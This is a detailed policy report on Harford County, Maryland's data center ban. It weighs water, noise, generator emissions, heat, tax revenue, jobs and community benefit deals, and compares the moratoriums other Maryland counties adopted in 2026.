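An inch of water on an acre is about 27,000 gallons. An 18-hole golf course that applied 12 inches to 60 acres over a season would use close to 20 million gallons a year, or an average of about 54,000 a day. Applying one inch in a dry week would take about 233,000 gallons a day.

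A course like that uses three times as much water as the Northern Virginia building, a bit over half as much as 100 megawatts of computers at Amazon's rate, and about 6 percent as much as a 100-megawatt data center cooled entirely by evaporation. The industry's comparison is fair for a small data center or an efficient large one, but far off for a big campus that evaporates water all year. Mountain Branch's irrigation records would be a better basis for the comparison than these assumptions, since closing the course would free up whatever water it now uses.

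The source of the water also matters. The Banner reported that golf courses often irrigate from ponds or wells, while most data centers that use water take it from the public drinking supply. Bill Vasilakopoulos had promised to use neither public water nor the aquifer, which would have removed most of the concern about the water's source if the developer kept the promise.

State permits provide some protection. According to the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Data Centers*, an operator that draws its own cooling water needs a permit with a withdrawal limit. An operator that buys water from a utility relies on the utility's permit, so the county or town has to decide how much the utility can spare.

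The best-documented water damage from Maryland's data center boom came from construction. In April 2024, crews drilling a fiber-optic route for Quantum Frederick released drilling fluid into nearby streams. The fluid contained bentonite, a nontoxic clay that can smother plants and animals on a streambed. Nature Forward counts at least 67 other state inspections that found the development out of compliance or in need of corrections, for problems such as sediment running into waterways. Any large construction project can cause this kind of pollution. Builders can prevent most of it, but the inspection record suggests that rules alone did not make them do so.

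### Noise

Most of a data center's everyday noise comes from cooling fans and chillers, which run day and night. The Banner reports that people living nearby describe a constant hum. It is usually too quiet to damage hearing but can disturb sleep and affect health.

The Tech Council says communities typically limit the noise to 50 to 60 decibels at the property line, which it compares to normal conversation or an air conditioner. Those figures are legal limits, not measurements. The top of the range exceeds Maryland's nighttime standard for residential areas, which is 55 decibels, or 50 for a steady tone. Noise as loud as a conversation can also disturb people when it continues outside a bedroom window all night.

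Sound from a single source drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so each additional foot reduces it less. People hear a ten-decibel drop as roughly half as loud. Moving a fan from 100 to 500 feet away reduces the noise by 14 decibels, but moving it from 500 to 1,000 feet reduces it by only six more.

If a data center produced 55 decibels at 500 feet, the setback in Paquette's draft, a house at 1,000 feet would get about 49 decibels and a house at 2,000 feet about 43. The noise would fall to 40 decibels, the World Health Organization's European guideline for outdoor noise at night, at a little over half a mile. Walls, earth banks and quieter fans can shorten that distance considerably, though wind and temperature can lengthen it on some nights.

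Ten times as many fans of the same kind add ten decibels, so a campus ten times larger needs about three times the setback to sound the same. Low frequencies also pass through walls easily and count for little on the usual decibel scale, so people indoors can still hear a hum from a data center that meets its noise limit.

Using less water may make a data center noisier, because air cooling needs more fans or chillers than evaporative cooling does. The simplest way to keep the promise about water use at Mountain Branch could therefore have put more machinery near Bryan Cornell's and Krissy Flatau's homes. The county would have needed to review the cooling design and the noise forecast together.

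Generators are louder but seldom run. A common specification for a large diesel generator in a good enclosure is 75 decibels at 23 feet. At 500 feet, that generator would produce about 48 decibels, which few people would notice during a daytime test. If 92 of them ran at that distance in a blackout, the level would be about 68 decibels.

### Diesel generators

The Frederick campus in Amazon's presentation would have 99 diesel generators, including 92 large ones of 2.75 megawatts each, and would store up to 668,900 gallons of fuel for them. Amazon says its generators run for less than ten hours a year on average, including emergencies, and that it usually tests them between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. The state allows them to run only for testing, maintenance and sudden emergencies such as a blackout.

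The main pollutants are fine soot, which harms the lungs and heart, and nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. Frederick County does not meet the federal ozone standard, and the Baltimore area, including Harford, has long failed to meet it too. The campus has to emit less than 25 tons of nitrogen oxides a year to avoid the stricter review that applies to major sources.

If Amazon's 92 large generators emitted at the federal limit for older "Tier 2" engines, they would reach 25 tons of nitrogen oxides after about 14 hours at full power. Newer "Tier 4" exhaust controls cut nitrogen oxides by about 90 percent, so the generators could run roughly ten times as long. But the controls work poorly until the exhaust is hot, and a short test may end before they take full effect. Amazon proposes to track for the state how much fuel the generators burn with and without the controls working.

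Frederick County now requires Tier 4 equipment or its equivalent, but only for site plans submitted after July 19, 2025. Amazon's plan was approved in February 2025, so seven of the smaller generators can have weaker controls.

Diesel generators nearly kept data centers out of Frederick County. Aligned Data Centers planned to install 168 of them, but Maryland's Public Service Commission refused to exempt them from the approval process for power plants, and Aligned withdrew. The Banner dates the withdrawal to 2024, but Conduit Street (2023) reported it in November 2023. A 2024 state law then exempted backup generators from that process. Aligned returned, and in 2025 the Maryland Department of the Environment approved 172 generators.

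The department's permits still limit how long and how hard generators can run, and the public can comment before the department issues one. But the 25-ton threshold applies to each campus separately. Amazon has a second campus 0.59 miles from the first, and Aligned's is also nearby. Regulators count them as separate facilities because they do not adjoin and, in Aligned's case, because another company controls the site. People nearby breathe the exhaust from all of them, and a long regional blackout would start most of their generators at once.

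In normal use, data centers appear to emit well below their permitted limits. The Banner reported that researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University found some facilities releasing 30 percent or more of their permitted emissions, which suggests that most release less, although the permitted totals are large where data centers cluster. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation's *Virginia Data Centers Lead Country on Polluting Emissions, Electricity Use* (2026) reported on a study that ranked Virginia first in the country on both measures. Virginia has more than a quarter of the nation's hyperscale data centers, so it would probably rank first even if each one were fairly clean.

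### Gas turbines in place of the grid

A campus that used its own gas plant instead of the grid would emit air pollution almost continuously. The plant would run for nearly all of the 8,760 hours in a year, compared with about ten hours for backup diesel generators.

The 137-megawatt load in the last section's example would use 1.2 million megawatt-hours a year. Gas turbines with the best controls emit roughly 0.05 to 0.1 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, so supplying that load would emit 30 to 60 tons a year. Turbines without catalytic controls could emit several times as much. Even the cleanest turbines would exceed the 25-ton threshold that Amazon's diesel generators have to stay under.

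A major source of air pollution in an area with an ozone problem must install very strict controls and offset its emissions with reductions elsewhere. The 2024 exemption for backup generators would not cover a gas plant built to power a data center, so the developer would also need the Public Service Commission's approval. The plant might be acceptable, as many modern gas plants are, although its neighbors would be living beside a power station.

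Taylor Frazier McCollum, the Prince George's County campaigner, told Nachman that people do not want to live near diesel generators or "have gas plants turned back on" for a data center. When a campus uses grid power, most of the exhaust is released at the power plants. The Mountain Branch proposal would have avoided straining the grid, but the exhaust would have been released in Joppa.

### Local heat

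Testimony at the June hearing also mentioned "temperature spikes." The fear has a sound basis in physics, but the effect beyond the site is likely to be modest.

A 100-megawatt data center gives off 100 megawatts of heat. Sunlight delivers about 75 megawatts to 100 acres of Maryland, averaged over day and night. A 100-megawatt data center on a 100-acre site would therefore release more heat than the site receives from sunlight.

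Wind quickly dilutes the heat. If a breeze of seven miles an hour carried it away in a stream of air 500 meters wide and 100 meters deep, the air would warm by about 1 degree Fahrenheit. It would warm more beside the exhaust fans and on still nights, and much less a mile or two away. An on-site gas plant would at least double the heat released, because turbines turn half or more of their fuel's energy into waste heat.

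Evaporative cooling reduces the warming, since most of the heat leaves as water vapor. Here too, saving water has a cost for the neighbors.

Satellite measurements can exaggerate the problem because they record surface temperatures rather than air temperatures. On a sunny day, a large dark roof is much hotter than grass, regardless of what the building is used for. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to compare air temperatures upwind and downwind of an operating campus, preferably before and after it opened.

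### The state study

The state study that was due on September 1, 2026, could replace some of these estimates with better evidence. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report* (2025), the Department of the Environment assesses environmental effects, the Maryland Energy Administration assesses energy, and the University of Maryland's business school assesses the economy. The Department of Legislative Services then combines their assessments into one report.

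The study started late because Governor Wes Moore vetoed the bill, and the Maryland General Assembly did not override the veto until December 16, 2025. That left eight and a half months before the deadline, instead of the 14 months allowed by the bill's original start date.

Frederick and several other counties were still waiting for the results on August 10, according to Nachman. The report, including its environmental findings, does not seem to have become public by early December, so it is probably late. The chapter on data centers in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Issue Papers* (2026), written for legislators before the January session, would be the natural place to look for news of the report.

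Good data for the study may also be hard to get. *Qualified Data Centers in Prince George's County* (2025), by the county's Data Center Task Force, called research on environmental impacts "limited at best" and said it often relied on information that was inaccurate or not public. A county that allows data centers can partly fix this by requiring operators to publish metered water use, generator hours and noise readings.

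### What rules can change

A data center's water use depends mostly on its design. A county can ban the use of drinking water for cooling or cap peak daily water use. It can also require Tier 4 emission controls on every generator, limit generator tests to weekday afternoons, and set a nighttime noise limit at the nearest homes that includes low frequencies. The Prince George's County task force recommended larger setbacks near homes, noise rules for generator tests, and a sustainability plan for projects that need special approval. It thought the economic benefits would outweigh the harms only if data centers were regulated.

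The county would have to set these limits together, because a strict water rule alone would push developers toward cooling systems that use more electricity and more fans and release more heat into the surrounding air.

Other effects depend on a data center's size. A 100-megawatt campus releases about 100 megawatts of heat, whatever its design. All of its essential equipment needs backup power, so larger campuses need more generators. Batteries could replace some of the diesel generators, but Amazon says a battery system that could last through a long blackout would be prohibitively large. Construction takes years, and the finished buildings cover land that was open before.

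A county can control these effects only by limiting the size of the campus. A 10-megawatt data center would give off a tenth of the heat of a 100-megawatt one and need roughly a tenth of the backup power. Its fans could be about ten decibels quieter at the same distance. But it would not be hyperscale, and Vasilakopoulos's developer might not have wanted to build it.

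## Tax revenue and jobs

The Maryland Tech Council complained that the ban "forecloses a generational economic opportunity," according to CBS News. For a county, most of that opportunity is property tax. A data center employs few people once it is running, but its buildings and computers are worth so much that the tax on them can noticeably help a county's budget.

### How a county taxes a data center

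Maryland counties tax land and buildings as real property, and business equipment as personal property. State assessors value both, and each county sets its own rates. For 2026–27, Harford charges $0.9779 per $100 of real property and $2.4448 per $100 of personal property, according to the Maryland Department of Assessments and Taxation (2026). The county therefore collects 2.5 times as much tax on servers as on a building of the same value.

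Servers lose their taxable value quickly. The Maryland Department of Assessments and Taxation's *Business Personal Property Form 2 Instructions* (2026) sets depreciation for computers at 30 percent of their original cost a year, until their taxable value reaches a minimum of 5 percent of that cost. If an operator installed $1 billion of servers and the first 30 percent came off before the first tax bill, Harford would collect $17.1 million in the first year, $9.8 million in the second, $2.4 million in the third and $1.2 million in the fourth.

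That averages $7.6 million a year if the operator then replaces everything, but $5.5 million if it keeps the servers for six years. PFM Group Consulting's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022), written for Prince William County, Virginia, warned that operators were keeping equipment longer, which reduced revenue. A large campus buys its servers in stages, which smooths the payments somewhat, but a county that budgets around a good year can still have a shortfall.

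Some counties do not tax this equipment. Frederick County, which has most of the state's data center construction, has no personal property tax on businesses. State law also lets any county reduce or eliminate the tax on data center equipment, so a developer could have asked Harford for a tax break.

### What the state gives away

Maryland exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment for up to 20 years, according to Government Technology's *Quantum Center Could Bring $41M in Tax Revenue to County*. The normal rate is 6 percent. AI servers cost very roughly $30 million per megawatt, so equipping a 100-megawatt campus could cost $3 billion, and the exemption would save the operator $180 million. If the operator replaced the equipment every four years, the savings would average $45 million a year.

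Maryland's sales tax exemption for data centers costs the state, not the county, because Maryland counties do not levy a sales tax. The state gets some money back through other taxes. The Baltimore consulting firm Sage Policy Group estimated these at $16.6 million a year for a 300-megawatt data center, or about $5.5 million per 100 megawatts. That estimate may be too high, because it includes $9.5 million from a charge of $0.00062 per kilowatt-hour. A 300-megawatt data center running at full power all year would owe only about $1.6 million from that charge.

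Maryland loses revenue from exempting a data center from tax only if the data center would have come without the exemption. Virginia offers a similar exemption, so some developers probably would not have come to Maryland otherwise. Ferris reported in *Battles over data centers intensify in the Maryland State House and communities* that a bill to repeal the state's data center tax exemptions failed in the 2026 session.

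### Forecasts and receipts

Supporters and opponents of data centers cite revenue figures that differ by a factor of several hundred.

| County | Kind of figure | What it covers | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | Receipts, tax year 2025 | Existing data centers | $552,176 |
| Prince George's | Forecast, 2025 | 800,000 square feet, 300 megawatts | $19.9 million |
| Calvert | Forecast, 2026 | 880,000 square feet | $44.6 million |
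| Frederick | Forecast, 2023 | A campus of about 16 million square feet | About $41 million |
| Frederick | Developer's projection, 2026 | The same campus | About $215 million |
| Prince William, Virginia | Receipts, tax year 2024 | All the county's data centers | $293.7 million |

Howard's figure is small because it covers little property. The Banner reported it as revenue from the county's data centers, but the Howard County Council analysis that gives the exact amount lists only one address, on Eternal Rings Drive. At Howard's tax rates, the county would collect $552,176 on about $53 million of buildings or $21 million of equipment. A hyperscale campus could be worth fifty times as much. Howard's receipts reflect what a small, older data center pays, so they are a poor guide to the revenue Harford turned down.

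The Prince George's forecast comes from Sage Policy Group's *The Economic & Fiscal Impacts of Data Center Development in Prince George's County* (2025), which the Tech Council commissioned. Sage modeled a building one-fifth the size of the 4.1-million-square-foot data center proposed at Landover Mall, though people often connect the two, and The BayNet (2026) described the forecast as covering a data center like Landover's. If the forecast is right, the whole Landover project would bring in closer to $100 million.

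Sage Policy Group's assumptions vary a lot from one study to the next. Its 2026 study, *The Economic & Fiscal Impact of a Data Center Development in Calvert County*, forecast more than twice as much revenue as its Prince George's County study, from a data center only 10 percent larger. Sage had assumed that construction in Prince George's would cost about $900 per square foot, which it called conservative, but for Calvert it used the developer's figure of about $1,700. It also assumed that the equipment in Calvert would be worth almost three times as much.

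Forecasts for Frederick County rose in the same way. Sage Policy Group's *The Economic & Fiscal Impact of a Data Center Development in Frederick County* (2023), also commissioned by the Tech Council, estimated that the campus would bring the county about $41 million a year in revenue. That study valued the buildings at $223 per square foot, according to MuniCap's *Frederick County Data Center Tax Revenue Analysis* (2023). MuniCap, the county's consultant, estimated $352 per square foot by comparing them with buildings that assessors had already valued.

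Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* reported that by September 2026 the developer was projecting about $215 million in tax. Since Frederick does not tax equipment, nearly all of it would have to come from land and buildings, which would need an assessed value of about $19 billion. That is roughly $1,200 to $1,500 per square foot, depending on whether the projection counts the campus before or after a planned reduction in size. Construction costs have risen since 2023, so the newer figure could be more accurate, but assessors have not yet confirmed it for a finished campus.

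Kelly Schulz of the Tech Council told Ferris that the campus would bring in over $200 million a year, about 40 percent of Frederick's budget. The percentage is wrong, since it implies a Frederick budget of around $500 million, and Harford spends far more than that with slightly fewer people.

The best evidence that data centers can generate substantial tax revenue comes from receipts in Virginia. Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025) recorded a 77 percent increase in tax revenue from data centers in a single year. About half of the total was real property tax. But Prince William has many data centers and has raised its tax rate on computer equipment to $4.15 per $100, 70 percent above Harford's.

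### An estimate for Harford

A 100-megawatt campus in Harford would probably have paid the county between $6 million and $30 million a year. The estimate uses Harford's 2026–27 tax rates and makes these assumptions:

- The campus is in the unincorporated part of the county and gets no tax discount.
- Its value is proportional to its power use, so it is worth a third as much as a 300-megawatt data center.
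- Assessors value the land and buildings at what they cost.
- The operator replaces its servers every four years.

Sage did not state the power draw of the Calvert data center. Its electricity tax figures for that data center are about 77 percent of those for the 300-megawatt data center in Prince George's, which suggests a draw of about 230 megawatts.

| Source of the values | Land and buildings | Equipment, average over four years | County tax per year |
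|---|---|---|---|
| Prince George's study | $267 million | $157 million | $6.5 million |
| Calvert study | $665 million | $579 million | $20.7 million |
| Calvert buildings, $3 billion of AI servers | $665 million | $938 million | $29.4 million |

The $20.7 million may be too high, because Sage assumed that equipment averages 63 percent of its first-year value over four years. The average is about 45 percent on the state's schedule, which would reduce the total to $16.5 million. All three totals leave out fees, income tax and any power plant on the site, which would add some taxable property.

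Conduit Street's *Harford Exec Cassilly Proposes Record Funding for Schools, Public Safety* (2026) put the county's proposed operating budget for fiscal 2027 at roughly $1.15 billion across all funds. The campus would have supplied 0.6 to 2.6 percent of that, or $63 to $289 per household. At $20.7 million, its contribution could have covered the $12.8 million that the budget set aside for preserving farmland.

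Some of the new tax revenue would have replaced state school aid, because Maryland gives less of it to counties with larger tax bases. The county would also have had to pay for inspections and emergency planning, though a data center adds no students to schools and little traffic after construction.

Elizabeth Bauer, an activist in Frederick County, complained to Ferris that officials look at revenue and ignore "the expenses that go along with it." She also called the Tech Council's claim that nearby property values rise "hogwash." If values fall instead, the neighbors would bear most of the loss. For example, if 200 homes worth $500,000 each lost a tenth of their value, the owners would lose $10 million, while the county would lose less than $100,000 a year in tax. The neighbors' loss would barely show in the county's budget, which is a good reason to negotiate compensation for them separately.

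### What Frederick was offered

In September 2026, Frederick County published a draft agreement with Catellus, the master developer of the campus on the old smelter site. Frederick County's *Community Benefit Agreement Feedback* (2026) listed the payments:

- $40 million for a community center and recreational space
- $30 million for renovating an elementary school
- $14.5 million for job training and technical education
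- $10.5 million for preserving farmland
- $10 million for earth banks, planting and trails
- $5 million for a community solar project to lower local energy bills
- $1 million for a fire engine

Catellus would also have cut the floor area by nearly 20 percent, reduced the campus's maximum drinking water use by 80 percent and set aside 433 acres as a nature reserve. In return, the county would have frozen the zoning and development rules for the site for eight years, with a possible five-year extension.

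Frederick County Executive Jessica Fitzwater announced a $110 million community benefits agreement as an achievement on September 1, but she rejected Catellus's application for it on September 14, according to Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Rejects Community Benefits Agreement* (2026). Frederick therefore never secured the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), which compares ten such agreements, mistakenly treats this one as a completed contract.

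The offer still shows roughly what a developer will pay for certainty about the rules, but it looks less generous compared with the tax revenue. The $110 million equals about six months of the county revenue that the developer projects from the campus. It is also less than two years of revenue from a personal property tax that Frederick does not collect, which MuniCap estimated in 2023 would bring the county another $67 million to $74 million a year. Catellus did promise to support state legislation that would let Frederick tax data center equipment, a tax Harford already has.

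Harford would also have had more bargaining power, because a developer there could build nothing until the council changed the law. Catellus already held development rights on part of its land when it made its offer. Before agreeing to consider a change, Harford could have demanded farmland preservation, noise limits and payments to the nearest homeowners.

Some places have made much worse bargains. The Federation of American Scientists found that Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will receive $18 million for a community fund while giving the developer an estimated $529 million in tax rebates. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, got $20 million without offering any tax break in its agreement. The terms for a project in St. Louis include no tax breaks and call for $30 per square foot, more than three times what Catellus offered per square foot of the reduced campus. The net value of a benefits package depends on how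 much tax revenue the county gives up.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Building a data center takes far more workers than running one. Sage forecast 3,365 construction jobs and 100 permanent jobs for the 300-megawatt data center in Prince George's County. The construction figure is in job-years, so one electrician who works on the site for two years counts as two jobs. Spread over two years, it equals an average of about 1,700 workers at a time.

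Scaled to 100 megawatts, the estimates in Sage's two studies come to between 1,100 and 1,600 job-years of construction and only 33 to 48 permanent jobs. There might be slightly more permanent jobs, because even a small campus needs guards and technicians at all hours. Most of the permanent jobs would be in management, engineering and security, with pay and benefits of nearly $100,000 a year.

Not all of these jobs would go to Harford residents. Sage assumed that residents fill 34 percent of the jobs in Prince George's County and 49 percent in Calvert County. At those rates, a 100-megawatt campus would permanently employ 11 to 24 Harford residents. The same share of the construction work would be worth more to residents while it lasted.

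Data centers also provide few jobs for the land they occupy. The Calvert project would have 110 employees on about 130 acres, and the 2023 forecast for Frederick was 1,700 jobs on 2,164 acres, both less than one job per acre. Landover, where the buildings would be much closer together, would have about six jobs per acre at Sage's rate of one employee for every 8,000 square feet.

Warehouses commonly employ about one person for every 2,000 square feet. At that rate, a warehouse at Harford's limit of 250,000 square feet would have about 125 workers, more than Sage's 800,000-square-foot data center, though most would earn less. A county can usually get more jobs from industrial land by using it for something other than a data center, but it may not find a better way to raise tax revenue with little traffic.

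Catellus projected 9,800 ongoing jobs in Frederick, a figure that almost certainly includes jobs at suppliers, restaurants and other businesses. If they were all on the site, there would be one for every 1,350 square feet. Government Technology reported only about 4,000 direct data center jobs in Loudoun County, at the center of the Northern Virginia cluster. The county collected $735 million from the industry in fiscal 2023.

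Sage's model estimates these indirect jobs from spending by a project and its employees. It does not subtract jobs the project displaces, such as those at a golf course that closes, or account for whether the workers would otherwise have been employed. These omissions matter most when builders are already busy. If electricians are scarce, a new campus draws many of them from other projects and adds fewer jobs than forecast.

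A county can penalize a developer financially for creating fewer jobs than it promised. In Warrenton, Missouri, a developer must create 35 jobs in each of two phases, at an average wage of at least $100,000, or make extra payments to the city. El Paso, Texas, reduces its tax grants if the developer creates fewer than 50 full-time jobs.

### Whether the jobs go elsewhere

Schulz made the same argument as the plumbers' union, telling Axios that billions of dollars "are going to be invested somewhere" (*Maryland becomes new data center battleground as demand soars*). She is probably right about the total investment, and many construction workers could follow the projects to other counties.

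Permanent staff would mostly live near the data center campus, so Harford loses those jobs when the campus is built elsewhere. There are only a few dozen of them per 100 megawatts, and the lost tax revenue is a larger loss to the county.

### Whether Harford needs the money

Anne Blocker told the council in June that the county was not struggling economically, and the budget supports her. Cassilly proposed record spending on schools and public safety with no increase in property or income tax rates, for the fourth year in a row. The general fund was to grow by 9.8 percent, or about $80 million, to nearly $897 million. That one-year increase is several times what a 100-megawatt campus would have paid. Harford also has the highest credit rating from all three major agencies.

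Prince George's County, by contrast, faced a deficit of about $92 million for fiscal 2027, and Sage presented the revenue it forecast partly as a way to help close that gap. A county that would otherwise have to lay off teachers has a much stronger reason to accept a data center.

However, Harford's finances could get worse. Michael Sanderson of the Maryland Association of Counties told Hines-Acosta that the state faces a $3 billion "budget crisis," and states in financial trouble tend to pass costs down to counties. Harford's budget already included more than $3 million in new local obligations for teacher pensions and private pre-kindergarten. In Warrenton, Virginia, which also bans data centers, Mayor Carter Nevill worries about how the town will pay for social services it lacks. Harford could repeal its ban if it ran short of money, but a data center campus would take years to approve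 and build, so the revenue would arrive too late for the next recession.

Twenty million dollars a year is substantial for a county, but it would not change Harford for a generation. The Tech Council's phrase fits better if it refers to the whole industry, since the ban excludes every future campus as well as the one at Mountain Branch. Harford would need about eleven 100-megawatt campuses, each bringing in $20.7 million a year, to supply a fifth of its operating budget. Together they would draw 1,100 megawatts, almost nine times the average demand of all the county's homes. Loudoun has had that kind of growth, and its data centers now provide nearly half of its property tax revenue. To raise revenue like Loudoun's, Harford would have to accept a similar landscape and a budget that depended on how often a few technology companies replaced their servers.

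## What happened in counties that chose a pause

Cassilly, Cornell and Flatau all argued that a moratorium would eventually let data centers in. Other Maryland counties have since passed enough moratoriums to partly test that prediction. On August 10, 2026, Nachman counted 13 counties with moratoriums. Calvert County's began on August 28 and Anne Arundel County's on November 26, bringing the total to at least 15 by early December.

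Only Frederick County has moved from a pause to permanent rules, and data centers are now under construction there. Several other counties have extended their pauses. None of the pauses is known to have ended in a ban.

| County | What it paused | Latest end date | Study | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick, 2023 | Data center development | Unclear | Work group, March 2024 | Permanent rules, a 2,600-acre zone, construction |
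| Frederick, 2026 | New applications and approvals | July 1, 2027 | State study | Extended by six months |
| Prince George's | Hyperscale development | July 2028 | Task force, November 2025 | Short pause followed by a two-year one |
| Baltimore County | Plans, zoning petitions and permits | December 2027 | Planning board, draft in July 2026 | Extended by a year |
| Montgomery | Data centers of 25 megawatts or more | Around the end of 2027 | Council drafting safeguards | Extended from 6 months to 18 |
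| Howard | Development plan approvals | November 2, 2027 | Task force | Still running |
| Anne Arundel | New applications | January 31, 2028 | Work group, due in September 2027 | Began on November 26 |
| Calvert | Site plan applications | End of February 2027 | Officials weighing options | Still running |

Most smaller counties chose a one-year pause. Queen Anne's County stopped taking applications on June 4, according to Hoodline's *Queen Anne's County Pauses Data Center Applications* (2026). Washington County (2026) followed on June 30, and Worcester County (2026) on July 21. Ceryanek (2026) reported in *Caroline County commissioners approve a one-year moratorium on new data centers* that Caroline County's pause covers only its unincorporated areas.

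### Frederick: a pause that ended in a data center zone

County Executive Jessica Fitzwater created Frederick's first pause in June 2023, along with a work group to recommend rules. Developers had bought 2,100 acres for a hyperscale campus two years earlier. Council member Renee Knapp, who served on the work group, told Nachman that Frederick differed from other counties because it already had a very large project to regulate.

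The work group reported in March 2024, but the rules took almost two more years. The county council passed a bill confining data centers to a special zone in September 2025 and adopted the zone's boundaries in January 2026, according to the Circuit Court for Frederick County's *Petition of Quantum Maryland, LLC, et al* (2026). The vote on the bill was 5-2, according to Government Technology's *Frederick County, Md., to Create Special Data Center Zone*. In 2025, before the rules were final, developers were already working on data centers under approved site plans, according to the Maryland Department of Planning.

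Frederick already allowed data centers on about 5,000 acres of industrial land, and its new zone covers about 2,600. According to the department, the county also wanted to prevent sprawl and keep industrial land elsewhere free for other employers. Frederick did follow the sequence Cassilly warned about, with a pause, then rules, then construction. But without the pause, it would probably still have had data centers, perhaps over a wider area.

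One part of the outcome fits his warning better, because a process meant to limit data centers made some farmland eligible for them. The council made the zone about 1,000 acres larger than the planning commission had recommended. The zone includes about 800 acres of prime farmland that the county's master plan had marked for preservation, according to the League of Women Voters of Frederick County's *LWVFC Statement on Frederick County Data Center Development* (2026). Land in the zone that lacks industrial zoning still needs a separate rezoning, which the council can refuse.

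### The referendum that Frederick's voters did not get

Opponents of the larger zone submitted 24,053 signatures to put it on the November ballot. The county's election director accepted 21,029, above the 15,611 required, and certified the petition in April. Four voters and seven companies then challenged the certification in court.

Frederick County's charter lets voters petition for a referendum on "a law" and lists four exceptions, none of them zoning. The county's Circuit Court found the wording ambiguous and consulted a recording of a 2011 meeting of the board that drafted the charter. Members had said zoning needed no referendum because it already had an appeals process. They left zoning off the list of exceptions so that the public would not think land-use rules were changing.

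The judge concluded that the zone could not go to a vote because the council had adopted it under state land-use law rather than through its ordinary power to pass laws. The petition also failed because it lacked the ordinance's full text. The Supreme Court of Maryland upheld the judgment in *In the Matter of Frederick County Data Center Referendum Committee* on June 30, 2026, the day it heard the case, and left its reasons for a later opinion.

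Harford's charter, by contrast, expressly allows petitions against zoning regulations. If a pause there had led to a law allowing data centers, opponents could have gathered signatures and forced a referendum. That protection, which Frederick's residents turned out to lack, weakens the case for skipping the pause.

### Frederick's second pause

Fitzwater ordered a new pause on July 1, the day after the ruling. It stopped the county from accepting, reviewing or considering applications through December 31 while the state finished its study, according to MeriTalk SLG. In September she extended the pause to July 1, 2027 (Gibson, 2026, *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer*).

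The order does not affect projects that already have approval. WCBM's *Maryland data center debate intensifies as local rules diverge* (2026) reported in August that the county had accepted applications covering nearly 1,300 acres, half the size of the zone, and that authorized construction was continuing. Steve Black, a nearby farmer who leads the Sugarloaf Alliance, a conservation group, told the station that the rules should have come "in advance of the data center industry setting up shop."

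Harford could also have chosen a pause. It had no pending application and no approved campus to exempt, so a pause would have blocked every kind of project that Frederick's second pause came too late to stop.

### Three counties that extended their pauses

Prince George's County first paused subdivision plans for data centers in September 2025, for 180 days, to give a 20-member task force more time. In November the task force published a 460-page report. It recommended requiring every data center to get a special exception, which would guarantee a public hearing, according to The BayNet.

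Prince George's County paused data center development rather than turning those recommendations into a law and starting to approve projects. An executive order in January held back permit applications, according to *Maryland Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of such measures. In July the council adopted a two-year moratorium on hyperscale development, WTOP reported in *Prince George's Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development* (2026). The council is using the time to draft comprehensive legislation.

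Baltimore County opened much of its zoning to data centers in 2024, before studying their demand for power and water. Its council paused approvals in February 2026 and made the pause retroactive to January 5, when the bill was introduced, so developers could not rush to file while the council debated. One developer was close to a deal with a data center operator. Councilman Izzy Patoka proposed ending the pause on August 30, but the council rejected it 5-2, according to The Banner.

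Baltimore County's planners recommended strict rules rather than a ban in a 51-page draft in July (The Banner, 2026). Data centers would go mainly in industrial areas, and never on farmland or within 750 feet of homes. The county would also stop approving them by right and deny them financial incentives. Council member David Marks proposed extending the pause by six months because, he said, a "lame-duck council probably shouldn't be rushing through it." In September the council extended it by a full year (Bansil, 2026), to December 2027.

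Montgomery County's old zoning classified data centers as cable communications systems, which were allowed anywhere in the county, according to MoCo Monitor's *Elrich Signs Six-Month Data Center Development Moratorium* (2026). County Executive Marc Elrich ordered a six-month pause in June, amid concern about a possible project in Dickerson. On July 28 the council voted for an 18-month pause, a compromise between proposals for six months and two years.

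Montgomery also wrote the kind of definition that Harford's ban lacks. The Banner (2026) reported that the council defined a data center as one or more buildings with a demand of at least 25 megawatts. Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles (2026) had asked for "some measure of regulatory certainty" in *Data Center Legislation*, a memo to their fellow council members, while the county worked out permanent safeguards. The definition provides some of that certainty, because the owner of a small telephone exchange can tell that the pause does not apply.

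### Howard, and the ban that Anne Arundel turned down

Howard County's zoning rules for data centers date from 1993, and its council could not change the zoning code until after the November election. The council unanimously passed a pause that ends on November 2, 2027, or earlier if a zoning amendment becomes law, according to CBS News. A task force will consider how to define data centers, where they could go, and whether to remove the county's tax credit for them.

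Anne Arundel County is the closest comparison to Harford because its council also seriously considered a ban. In July, all the council members jointly introduced a bill to remove data centers from every zoning district that allowed them, including the three industrial districts where they were legal by right. On September 21, the council voted unanimously to replace the proposed ban with a 15-month moratorium (Gellman, 2026, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*).

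Anne Arundel County Council's *Bill No. 63-26* (2026) contains both the proposed ban and the pause. The proposed ban was much more precise than Harford's. It defined a data center and exempted government facilities and server rooms of less than 2,500 square feet that support a building's main use. A hospital's small server room would clearly have stayed legal, while under Harford's law the planning director decides whether it is.

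The moratorium requires a work group of council and executive appointees, including experts in energy, water, air quality and noise. Its report is due ten months after the law took effect, which leaves about four months to pass rules before the pause ends. Until then, the council may not consider other data center legislation except in an acute emergency. This restriction keeps developers from winning looser rules early but also prevents the council from returning to a ban unless the work group recommends one. A later council could probably repeal the restriction.

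The law also has gaps. The moratorium took effect on November 26, more than seven weeks after the final vote, and plans filed before then can proceed. Harford's emergency ban gave developers no such chance to file. Existing data centers can also expand onto adjoining land. Gellman gives the example of the 109,455-square-foot Sandy Farms facility in Severn, which is about the size of the one on Carsins Run Road.

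### Did the pauses open the door?

Cassilly was right that pauses lead to rules. Washington County said its regulations would be "the foundation that guides future proposals," and Anne Arundel's law states that its pause "is not intended to prohibit data storage center development permanently." Baltimore County's planners could have recommended a ban but did not.

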